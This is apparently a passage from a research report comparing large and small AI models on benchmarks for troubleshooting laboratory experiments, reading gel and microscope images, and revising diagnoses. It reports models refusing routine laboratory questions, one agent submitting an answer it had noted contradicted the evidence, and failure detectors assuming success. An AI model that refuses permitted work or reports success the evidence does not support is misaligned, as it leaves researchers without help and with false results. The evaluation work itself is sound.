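*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder successor, ProtocolQA2, with 125 tasks. The protocols are longer, some are unpublished, and in some tasks the model has to find the error in a PDF of the protocol. Experts chose errors that would clearly spoil the result, such as a changed incubation temperature. The prompt asks for a single important error, because models tend to suggest several changes at once. Otherwise, a model could get the PCR problem right without diagnosing anything, by listing the reagents, the template and the temperature.

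Laurent and colleagues tested only frontier models, such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across the task types that both benchmarks cover, these models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. Much of their earlier success therefore depended on short texts and multiple-choice options.

BioLP-bench, from 2024, is closer to proofreading. The model reads protocols for 11 laboratory techniques, including PCR and DNA sequencing. In each protocol, it must find a mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore harmless changes. The model answers in its own words and another model grades the answer, so guessing is much less likely to succeed than in BioProBench's error-spotting task, where random guesses would be right half the time.

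### Testing know-how that nobody has published

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from unpublished protocols because a model may have read published ones, and other people's comments on them, during training. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, and they had to significantly change several steps in any that came from a publication. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each about a realistic mistake, such as homogenising a sample badly, and the failure it caused. The model has to identify and correct the mistake.

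Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its bar at their 80th percentile, which was 36.4% of questions correct. No model reached the bar in August 2025. That result is more than a year old and a poor guide to current frontier models.

OpenAI's assessment also suggests that scores depend heavily on the answer format. On another unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, this one multiple-choice, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, although none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. Models are plausibly better at recognising the right explanation than at thinking of it, but the two tests also cover different subject matter, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

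The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether models can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025 because such help can be used for both beneficial research and harm. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review, editing and trials with non-experts. The final set has 221 questions that include an image and 101 that are text only.

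The questions also have a multiple-response form, in which any number of the listed statements may be true. If there are five statements and only the exact set of true ones earns credit, a guess has about a 3% chance of being right, so low scores on this test are better than they look. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them.

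SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test is more relevant to an ordinary laboratory. It has 200 multiple-response questions on practical troubleshooting, and the median expert scores 33%.

### Frontier models after 2025

Scores on the VCT kept rising after o3. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 61.0%, according to LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*. In 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model that scored higher than any other it had evaluated. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than a dozen measures and models from nine companies, and the organization concludes from it that frontier models have passed human-expert baselines. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher calls many biology tests "pretty much saturated".

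Passing the expert baseline means different things on different tests, because the baseline is an average on the VCT, a median on the molecular biology test and an 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench. The baselines may also understate what experts can do, since the experts have to work from a written description. In their own laboratories, they could look at the sample or run a control, which is probably when tacit knowledge helps most.

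Refusals also make frontier scores hard to compare. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35 to 90% of the questions on the molecular biology test and a related one. Suppose a model refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right. Its score is 30% if refusals count as wrong and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 60% figure may be too high if the model refuses the harder questions.

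### Changes that scientists really made

All the tests so far rely on experts to invent or recall a problem. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started from records of real work instead. They work at Benchling, which runs a platform that laboratories use to manage their protocols. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on that platform for their own experiments. They used each difference to write a question and as the basis for a marking scheme, which at least two experienced scientists then reviewed. This produced 149 tasks from 96 protocols.

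Only 29 of the tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. In those, the model is shown a failed or odd result and must give the probable causes, along with a remedy or a check that would tell the causes apart. Unlike ProtocolQA, these tasks give some credit for choosing a good next check. Another 38 tasks involve finding flaws in a plan and 35 involve interpreting a measurement, which are also part of troubleshooting.

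A grading model awards 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion in the marking scheme, and important criteria have larger weights:

Score = Σ (weight × points) ÷ Σ (weight × 2)

For example, suppose naming the right cause has a weight of 3 and recording the change has a weight of 1. An answer that names the cause perfectly but doesn't record the change scores 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

Each model could search the web and attempted every task ten times. The last column of the table gives each model's average score when only its best answer to each task is counted.

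| Model | Open weights | Average score (%) | Best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 41.3 | 52.7 |
| Inkling | Yes | 39.4 | 54.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | No | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | 36.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 34.1 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 5 leads clearly, but the open models are competitive with the rest, and Kimi K3 is statistically tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. The open models lost some marks because of faulty formatting. GLM 5.2 gave unusable responses in 12% of its attempts, which Sivakumar and colleagues scored as zero. If their usable answers are typical, GLM 5.2 would average about 42% without the formatting problem, and Kimi K3 about 48%. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost marks by refusing 7% of these routine requests.

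Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol when only the best of ten answers counts, because its answers vary more. But picking the best answer requires the marking scheme, and a researcher without one would still have to work out which of ten different diagnoses to believe.

Sivakumar and colleagues looked informally at the failures and found that the models were relatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. The models were weaker on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which explanation or approach an expert would consider most likely or best. The researchers think this may explain the pattern of scores on troubleshooting and on adapting procedures.

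In terms of the PCR example, the models seem able to revise their probabilities when a result comes in, but start with poor ones. If so, this favours domain data, since a laboratory's own records are a natural place to find which causes are common there. The records could be used as training data or as a searchable memory, so the finding doesn't favour tuning over the middle view.

No human experts took the test, so the scores don't show how a good scientist would compare with Claude Opus 5. The tasks are also harder than most everyday adjustments to a protocol. The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was one of the models tested. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it raised its own score by about 11 points and the others' by 3 to 7, but it came first under both graders. More importantly, Sivakumar and colleagues tested no small open model, so the results show only that a model with open weights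 can perform well.

### What a small model built for code scored

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is better evidence about the effect of model size. It is a small model, with 32 billion parameters, that Meta built to write and reason about computer code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares it with three larger open models on troubleshooting in biology. The report is dated May 2026, but all four models are from 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The report includes no expert score for BioLP-bench.

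| Who answered | BioLP-bench | Molecular biology test | VCT, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 33.0 | 22.0 |
| CWM | 17.7 | 32.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5 | 38.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 41.8 | 27.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0 | 47.4 | 40.7 |

CWM roughly matched the experts on both tests that have an expert baseline, though its scores there have margins of error of about ±6 points. The VCT comparison may also be slightly unfair to one side, because the experts' 22.0% is almost identical to their average on the full test, where most questions include an image.

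CWM, a small model that Meta built for another field, matched human specialists on written questions about practical laboratory problems. This counts against the strongest version of the view that troubleshooting needs a large general model. But the specialists' scores were low, and CWM still got about three-quarters of the virology questions wrong. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 7 to 17 points higher than CWM on all three tests.

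Size explains that lead only partly. Qwen3-Coder, which is also built for code, has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as CWM. Yet it scored about 5 points lower than CWM on BioLP-bench, a gap larger than the margins of error can explain. It beat CWM on the other two tests, but by margins small enough to be chance. gpt-oss-120b has about a quarter of Qwen3-Coder's parameters and uses about 5 billion of them at a time. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, which may help more on these questions than extra parameters do. It is too big to count as a small model, but it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, so a well-equipped laboratory could run it locally.

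CWM's scores only indirectly support the view that domain data is enough. They suggest that general training already teaches a model a fair amount of practical biology, which a developer could build on when tuning the model for a laboratory. They don't show how much the tuning would add, because Meta tested CWM only as released, without further training in biology.

### The missing comparison

The obvious way to test the two main views is with a model of CWM's size that has good biology training, but none of these comparisons includes one. Laurent and colleagues tested frontier models on ProtocolQA2. Neither Sivakumar and colleagues nor Meta included a small domain-tuned model. The closest model tested on TroubleshootingBench is OpenAI's further-trained version of gpt-oss-120b, which did not reach the expert bar and is nearly four times the size of CWM.

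Hsu and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on biology questions and tested it on ProtocolQA. It scored lower than the smaller of the two gpt-oss models. It also scored about 7 points lower than CWM, which got 53.1% in Meta's own run of the multiple-choice version. Both of those models are larger than Hsu and colleagues' model, which may explain their higher scores. However, Hsu and colleagues' training questions were not mainly about troubleshooting, and the two teams may have set up the test differently.

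Small differences in set-up can affect scores as much as the training did. Meta tested CWM on ProtocolQA with six versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a question), and the scores ranged from 48.6% to 53.1%. CWM scored highest with no system prompt and lowest when instructed to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts. This 4.5-point range is wider than the 3.5 points that Hsu and colleagues' model gained from its biology training.

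Thoth, the small model trained on protocols, is a more hopeful precedent because training made it much better at spotting errors on BioProBench. BioLP-bench tests a similar skill and leaves less room for guessing. A large gain on BioLP-bench, using protocols Thoth had not seen, would be much better evidence that tuning teaches a model to recognise what makes an experiment fail.

### How quickly smaller models catch up

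Small models may soon do as well as today's frontier models. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It plotted each group's best scores by release date and measured the average time between the two trends. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

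The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each, assuming the model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens in one answer, which would more than double the memory needed for the text. By the same arithmetic, only about 25 billion parameters would then fit. Keeping a long record of failed attempts in a troubleshooting model's context would also leave less memory for parameters.

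The lag is shorter when open models of any size are included. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. This method is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up once the older frontier model is no longer significantly better. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Lags also vary by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a furniture assembly test that uses photographs.

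None of these estimates is for troubleshooting experiments, but the VCT scores fit them reasonably well. The larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 40.7% on the text-only questions, close to the 43.8% that o3 had scored on the whole test in April. CWM, released around the same time, scored little more than half as much as gpt-oss. So open models had nearly caught up with o3 within about four months, but this small one had not. However, CWM was built for code, so another small model might have scored higher.

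If the 6-to-12-month lag has held since 2025, a model that runs on one gaming card now would match frontier models from between late 2025 and mid-2026 on general benchmarks. It might do less well in laboratory work. Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to prepare a model for, is consistent with this. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open models of all sizes do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. A laboratory can similarly test candidate models on its own unpublished past failures.

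## Whether small models can read images, plots and video of results

In a written test, someone has already looked at the photograph of the gel and reported "no band". A model that could read the photograph would save the researcher from having to describe it and might notice something she left out. It could also misread the photograph and base its diagnosis on a result that didn't occur. Pictures and files seem to be difficult even for a specialised large model. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of LifeSciBench's text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with files or web links.

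### How a model takes in a picture

A vision-language model is a language model with two added parts, a vision encoder and a projector. The vision encoder divides a picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers that describes its contents. The projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture together with the question and writes an answer one token at a time.

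Small details can get lost when the encoder turns a picture into numbers. Suppose each square is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. A picture of 1,536 by 768 pixels is then divided into 1,152 squares (48 × 24). A faint gel band 30 pixels long and 3 pixels thick would fill less than a tenth of one square. Unless the encoder has been trained to pick up such faint marks, its numbers for that square may be almost the same as for an empty one. The language part never gets the original pixels, so it can't recover the missing detail unless it has a tool for enlarging the picture.

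Encoders learn which details matter mostly from pictures on the web. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that those pictures include too little transparent glassware and too few reflective liquids and subtle errors. The *LabOS Segmentation Dataset*, a set of labelled pictures of laboratory equipment, focuses on objects that general models typically struggle with, such as small plastic tubes, coloured caps and the separate holes in a tube rack. Putting a sample in the wrong hole is a serious mistake that changes very little in the picture.

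Models usually process only a sample of a video's frames, so they can miss brief events. If a model gets 32 frames from a five-minute recording, the frames are about ten seconds apart, and a two-second slip of the pipette would probably fall between two of them.

### Gels, spectra and microscope images

Large models are still poor at reading laboratory results. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 161 short-answer questions, with no options to choose from, about images of the kinds biologists produce at work, including gels, cell counts and maps of circular DNA. Lau and colleagues kept a question only if independent experts agreed on the answer, at once or after discussion. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right 26.5% of the time. The best score was 30.4% on gels and similar images, and 21.7% on counting cells and other measurements.

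A language model then sorted the mistakes by cause. Between 83% and 93% of each model's errors came from misreading or misinterpreting the picture, such as miscounting or choosing the wrong lane. Only 2.3% to 6.4% came from applying a scientific principle wrongly, so gaps in the large models' broad knowledge seldom caused their errors on these questions. A small model with a better-trained vision encoder could therefore beat them, but Lau and colleagues did not test one.

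Some image features are much easier for models to identify than others. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 scored above 95% on features that affect the whole image, such as the stain. But both open and closed models averaged only about 30% at identifying the plant and the organism infecting it, which depends on fine structure.

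*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) found similar unevenness with a test called MaCBench. The four models tested averaged 77% at recognising laboratory equipment, but 35% at interpreting two common kinds of spectrum and 24% at interpreting images from an atomic force microscope. With X-ray diffraction patterns, which are plots whose peaks help identify a crystal, the models found the tallest peak 74% of the time but ranked the peaks correctly only 28% of the time. Ranking takes more steps, and in every comparison the models did worse when a task needed more than one step.

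Those models are two years old, so their scores don't show how well current ones perform. The models did better whenever they received the same information as text, improving by nearly 35% at finding the positions of peaks. Instruments usually save the numbers behind a plot, so a laboratory can often give a small model those numbers instead, but a gel photograph has no such data behind it.

Small specialised programs can also read the results. *SpecX* (2026) compared general language models with convolutional networks, which learn to recognise patterns along a curve, on questions about molecules and their spectra. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored well below the networks, though neither is a current frontier model and neither was tuned for the task. The result is still consistent with the middle view, since a small language model could call such a network as a tool and work with its output.

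The best result for a small tuned model comes from microscopy. In *MicroVQA++*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) had a large model write questions from the figures and captions of research papers, removed those that didn't match the image, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of the remaining questions. The tuned model equalled GPT-5 on MicroVQA, an existing multiple-choice test. MicroVQA covers proposing hypotheses and follow-up experiments as well as interpreting images, so it tests some of the reasoning that troubleshooting requires.

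However, the training images are not typical of failed experiments, because researchers mostly publish images that came out well, with captions that explain what they show. A blurred image from a stain that didn't take rarely gets into a paper. Li, He and colleagues show that a small model can learn to interpret good microscope images from 20,000 examples, but a laboratory would still have to supply images from failed experiments.

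### Training on 20,000 simulated robot runs

Wang and colleagues solved the shortage of failures by simulating them. They used a simulated chemistry laboratory in which a robot arm grasps beakers, pours, stirs and opens a drying oven. To make a run fail, they shifted the arm's planned positions, changed physical properties such as friction, or altered the plan so that the robot skipped a step or picked up the wrong object. The collection has more than 20,000 runs, including successful ones made under the same conditions as the failures. There are 11 types of failure in five categories:

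- Perception: the arm misjudges where to grasp an object, where to put it down, or where to operate something such as a door handle.
- Grasping: the gripper doesn't close properly, or the object slips.
- Motion: the arm twists into the wrong position, or stops too early.
- Logic: the robot leaves out a step, or does the steps in the wrong order.
- Safety: the robot breaks a laboratory rule, or doesn't put equipment back where it belongs.

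The model gets one picture made up of frames from several cameras at key moments, with the time step printed in the corner of each frame. It has to list the robot's actions, decide whether anything went wrong, name the frame where it happened, judge how serious it was, choose its category and propose a correction. The right answers come from the simulator's records, and GPT-5.4 put them into words.

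Wang and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They retrained the whole vision encoder and projector, but added only a low-rank adapter to the language part. They thought the vision part needed a lot of training on glassware, while the language part already had reasoning skills worth preserving.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Familiar" means objects and scenes like those in the training data.

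| Model | Setting | Did anything fail? | Which frame? | How serious? | Which category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Familiar | 52.3 | 15.9 | 47.1 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | Familiar | 59.5 | 5.6 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| Tuned model | Familiar | 90.8 | 77.2 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
| Tuned model | New objects | 79.2 | 60.2 | 53.1 | 59.9 |
| Tuned model | New scenes | 85.6 | 74.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| Tuned model | New objects and scenes | 71.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 | 48.7 |
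| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | New objects and scenes | 62.8 | 4.8 | 43.3 | 30.7 |

In familiar settings, the tuned model did far better than GPT-5.4, which was little better than chance at noticing failures. But GPT-5.4 had no training on these runs, and some of the questions depend on the collection's own labels. In one run, the robot holds a glass rod at the wrong angle and can't get it into the beaker. The collection labels this a safety failure because the liquid doesn't get stirred properly, but someone new to the labels could reasonably call it a motion failure. Asking whether anything failed, and in which frame, is a fairer test of an untuned model.

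The score for proposing corrections is even less fair. It measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, and the references follow a small set of templates that the tuned model was trained on. GPT-5.4 could propose a good correction in different words and score close to zero.

The tuned model lost much of its advantage when both the objects and the scene were new. Its lead over the untuned model fell from 31 points to 8 at noticing failures, and from 35 points to 3 at judging how serious they were. The untuned model's score for noticing failures rose slightly, so the new settings were no harder for it on that task. The tuned model had therefore probably learned cues specific to the look of particular beakers and benches. It was still much better than the untuned model at finding the frame where the failure happened. This part of the comparison did not include GPT-5.4.

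### Which part of the model had to learn

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the model in other ways and tested them in familiar settings. With the vision encoder and projector frozen during training, the model detected failures correctly 81.1% of the time, found the right frame 60.2% of the time and chose the right category 61.2% of the time. These scores are 10 to 17 points below the main version's, so retraining those parts helped.

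Still, the frozen version kept more than two-thirds of the improvement over the untuned model on each of the three questions, so most of the gain must have come from adapting the language part. The original encoder was evidently capturing much of the relevant detail, and the model had to learn to use it. A laboratory with little computing power could therefore train an adapter and leave the vision part unchanged.

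Retraining every parameter, including the whole language part, did worse than the mixed approach on all four measures reported. That fits the evidence on forgetting, where larger changes to a model often did more damage. The model also found the right frame 6.6 points less often when the time steps were not printed on the frames.

### What the robots gained

Wang and colleagues then used the tuned model to supervise two robot control programs. Both were tested on picking, placing and pouring, and one was also tested on opening and closing an oven. When the model detected a failure, it wrote a correction, which a fixed dictionary converted into movements. Success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points in all eight combinations of program and task.

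Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, so a gain of 4 points is one extra success and a gain of 16 points is four. In total, the robots succeeded in 82 of 200 attempts without the supervisor and 100 of 200 with it. All eight rates are unlikely to have improved by luck, but the comparison doesn't include a robot that simply tried again after a failure, which might have improved too. Even with the supervisor, one program closed the oven in only 5 of 25 attempts.

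The training data are entirely simulated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real laboratories will look different. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* takes a similar approach to automated laboratory work, using a vision-language model on a local computer to inspect the robots' work.

More important for troubleshooting, these failures are visible while they happen. When a beaker slips out of the gripper, the recording shows both the failure and its immediate cause. A video of the failed PCR could show that the researcher forgot to fill a tube, but the template DNA could be badly degraded without anything looking wrong. Wang and colleagues' model can usefully detect visible failures, but nobody has tested whether it can explain a result that such failures don't account for.

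### Tuned detectors on unfamiliar robots

Other models built to detect robot failures have done badly outside the data they were trained on. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) gathered 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. Five of the models were failure detectors with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all five scored 0.2 to 8.8 points lower than the general models they were built from.

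The detectors' published scores had looked much better, partly because of how their developers measured them. Navasardyan and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = (share of failures recognised + share of successes recognised) ÷ 2

The failure detector RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test where about 80% of the attempts were failures. In FailBench, it correctly identified all 30 failures from its developers' real-robot data, but it also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy there was (1.00 + 0.07) ÷ 2, or 53%. A laboratory that tests a model only on failed experiments could easily overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

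Another detector, Guardian, came within 0.2 points of its base model, but only because tuning improved its scores on two sets its own developers made. On the other eleven, it averaged 59.6%, compared with 63.9% for the base model.

The general models were not reliable either. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 77%. Gemma-4-31B, a small model by this report's definition, came second with 75%, so small size was not the detectors' main problem. No model scored above 60% on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, a difference that can be only a few dozen pixels.

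When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to assume success. In one recording, a gripper appears from one camera's angle to be holding some grapes, but two other cameras show the grapes still on the table. Gemma had all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. A laboratory model with this bias might report that a tube received its reagent because the pipette went to the right place.

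Navasardyan and colleagues had a model choose the relevant part of the picture and then crop to it. This raised Gemini's average by about 2 points, but Gemma gained less than 1 point when it did both steps itself. Better evidence may help more than cropping, since four of the sources recorded force or sound and none of the models received it. Similarly, a balance could show whether liquid had gone into a tube.

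### Watching people at the bench

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) tested models on video of human researchers rather than robots. Seven researchers wore cameras or smart glasses during more than 200 sessions of real laboratory work, and experts marked errors such as wrong timings and lapses in sterile technique. The models had to write out the procedure in the video or identify what had gone wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at describing the procedure, scoring 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 5. Leading models scored only about 2 for finding errors.

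Cong and colleagues next trained versions of the open model Qwen-VL on laboratory videos, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. All four versions, with 7, 32, 72 and 235 billion parameters, did better than the models they were built from. The largest detected errors with more than 90% accuracy, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this version is more than seven times the size limit for a small model, and its test videos came from the same collections as its training videos.

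The claims for the released small version, cong-lab's *LabOS-VLM-7B*, are more cautious. It is an adapter for the language part of a 7-billion-parameter model, with the vision part frozen. Its developers warn that it may do worse with other prompts or types of input, and that a person must still review its output.

In a demonstration by Cong and colleagues, a system distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones in video of someone setting up a PCR. Only the correctly prepared reactions later produced a bright band. For the researcher with the empty lane, a recording like this could reveal a forgotten reagent without another experiment. It would give the model evidence that no written test includes and that the researcher might not remember.

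### What narrow training supplies

*LabProc and Tacit*, which tests models on laboratory video, most clearly separates visual skill from wider knowledge. Tacit is a video encoder with only 300 million parameters and no language component. Its developers trained it further on laboratory footage in 28 minutes for $1.30. On clips that differ only in movement, Tacit scored 66.7% and Claude Opus scored 57.6%. Claude Opus led by 41 points at recognising the state of an experiment from a single frame, plausibly because its training text described those states.

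Tacit is also very poor at telling how far a movement has progressed, which matters for timing errors. Its training made this worse by teaching it to treat different moments of the same state as alike. More footage of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help if the training method discards the relevant detail.

A small model with narrow training can therefore do much of the routine visual checking if the laboratory's equipment and camera angles stay about the same. For PCR, it could plausibly learn to report whether the size ladder is visible, whether a lane is empty and whether someone skipped a tube. These questions are narrow and have clear answers, and a laboratory could check the model against its own photographs.

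Outside knowledge matters more when the picture shows something the training examples didn't cover. If the lane contains a long smear, the DNA may have degraded or the researcher may have used too much template. Training on empty lanes and clean bands would not teach a model either explanation. The small model could pass a description of the smear to a larger model, so the photograph would stay in the laboratory. But it would have to detect the smear and describe it accurately, and even the frontier models in *VIALS* made most of their mistakes when reading the picture.

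## Whether models revise a diagnosis as results come in

Reading a result correctly helps only if the model then updates its diagnosis. Suppose the researcher with the empty PCR lane runs the control with a good template, and that lane is empty too. Her old template is now an unlikely cause, so the next check should distinguish a reagent problem from a temperature problem. A model could read both gels correctly and still suggest a check that would give the same result in either case. Days later, it might overlook that she had already replaced the template. It might also note the second empty lane but still list the template as the likely cause.

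### Eight kinds of scientific task

The most detailed evidence on how models handle results as they arrive comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the larger gpt-oss model, each in two scaffolds. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other, it makes tool calls in a structured format.

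Four of the domains mostly require carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth requires planning how to make a molecule from chemicals that are for sale. In the other three, the agent has to work out something hidden: a molecule from its spectra, a network of resistors from measurements between its points, or the metal ions in a solution.

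The ion task is the closest to troubleshooting. The agent can add reagents, heat the sample, spin it in a centrifuge or hold it in a flame, and a simulator calculates what the agent would see. The sample is limited, so wasted tests leave less for later ones. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. On the hardest version, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

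To examine how the agents had reached their answers, the team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs, for example as forming a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or updating a belief. The model also marked which steps depended on which. On a sample of 25 runs, its labels agreed with people's 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Runs in which it appears (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71 |
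| The agent gathers a result and carries on without using it | 68 |
| The agent states a hypothesis and designs no test of it | 53 |
| The agent revises a belief because evidence refuted it | 26 |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7 |

The 68% figure somewhat overstates the problem for troubleshooting. The rate was 82% in the procedural domains, where an agent following a sound procedure may not need every result, and 60% in the three domains where the agent had to find something hidden. A run also counts toward these rates if the agent neglects just one result, and the labels cover only what the agent wrote down. Still, an agent that neglects evidence in 60% of its investigations would be a poor guide to a failed experiment.

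In one molecular simulation, the agent mistook a folder for a file, blamed the loss of atoms from the simulation on the heating rate, and revised none of its six hypotheses across three errors. In another run, the agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the spectrum showed a signal from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway.

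Agents did better at procedural tasks when given the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run. On the harder problems, which involved ions, spectra and synthesis planning, they improved only when given almost the whole run. Their success was also inconsistent. Without this help, the chance that they would solve the same ion or spectrum problem on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

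### What the 41.4% and the 1.5% measure

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to success. They first gave the three models separate questions on the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires, and estimated each model's abilities from its answers:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, *a* measures how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

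They then predicted each agent's success rate from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

These are shares of the differences in success among these agents that the statistical model could explain. If all three models had reasoned equally well, reasoning ability would have explained none of the differences, however much the tasks depended on it. The scaffold's share is small partly because the two scaffolds supplied the same tools in the same kind of loop and differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. Neither had a store of solved cases like LabCompiler's, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of how much such a store could add.

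Agents did better when the model inside them reasoned better, so the 41.4% gives some support to the view that troubleshooting needs a large general model. But although the stronger models formed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, the structure of their reasoning was much the same. A laboratory that chose the strongest of the three would have gained knowledge and more accurate execution, but not reliable revision of its diagnoses. The comparison didn't include a small domain-tuned model, so we don't know whether one would do any worse. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may neglect evidence less often.

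A scaffold designed to force revision can change an agent's behaviour considerably. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had GPT-5.5 investigate which crystal structures a simulation program favours, and why. Their scaffold keeps a register of hypotheses, each with a probability that the agent can change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported at a probability of 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. For an ordinary planning agent with the same model, 83% of classified steps were tests and none were belief updates. With the register, the agent updated its beliefs after new evidence 78% of the time.

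The scaffold partly accounts for that improvement, because it prompts the agent for updates. The evidence also comes from three runs of each kind. The agent never overturned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 0.7, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that it may not have tested its highest-rated hypotheses severely enough. They found that less capable models used the register less fully, so a laboratory can't assume that the same scaffold would work as well with a small model.

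### Larger and smaller models in a simulated biology laboratory

Comparing models from the same family gives a better idea of the effect of size. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a test called SciGym, which uses published mathematical models of processes such as cell signalling. The agent gets a list of the substances involved but not the reactions between them. It can run experiments for up to 20 rounds, changing the starting amount of a substance and receiving simulated measurements over time. It can analyse these in Python before it submits the reactions it proposes.

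The main measure compares the amounts that the agent's reactions predict with the true amounts. It divides each difference by the size of the amounts involved, so an error of one unit counts for more when the true amount is 2 than when it is 200, and then averages the results. A perfect prediction scores 0. The table also gives the share of true reactions for which the agent found exactly the right ingredients and products. The scores are averages over 137 systems.

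| Larger and smaller model | Error, larger | Error, smaller | Reactions found, larger (%) | Reactions found, smaller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 0.32 | 0.42 | 32 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.63 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | 0.60 | 29 | 23 |

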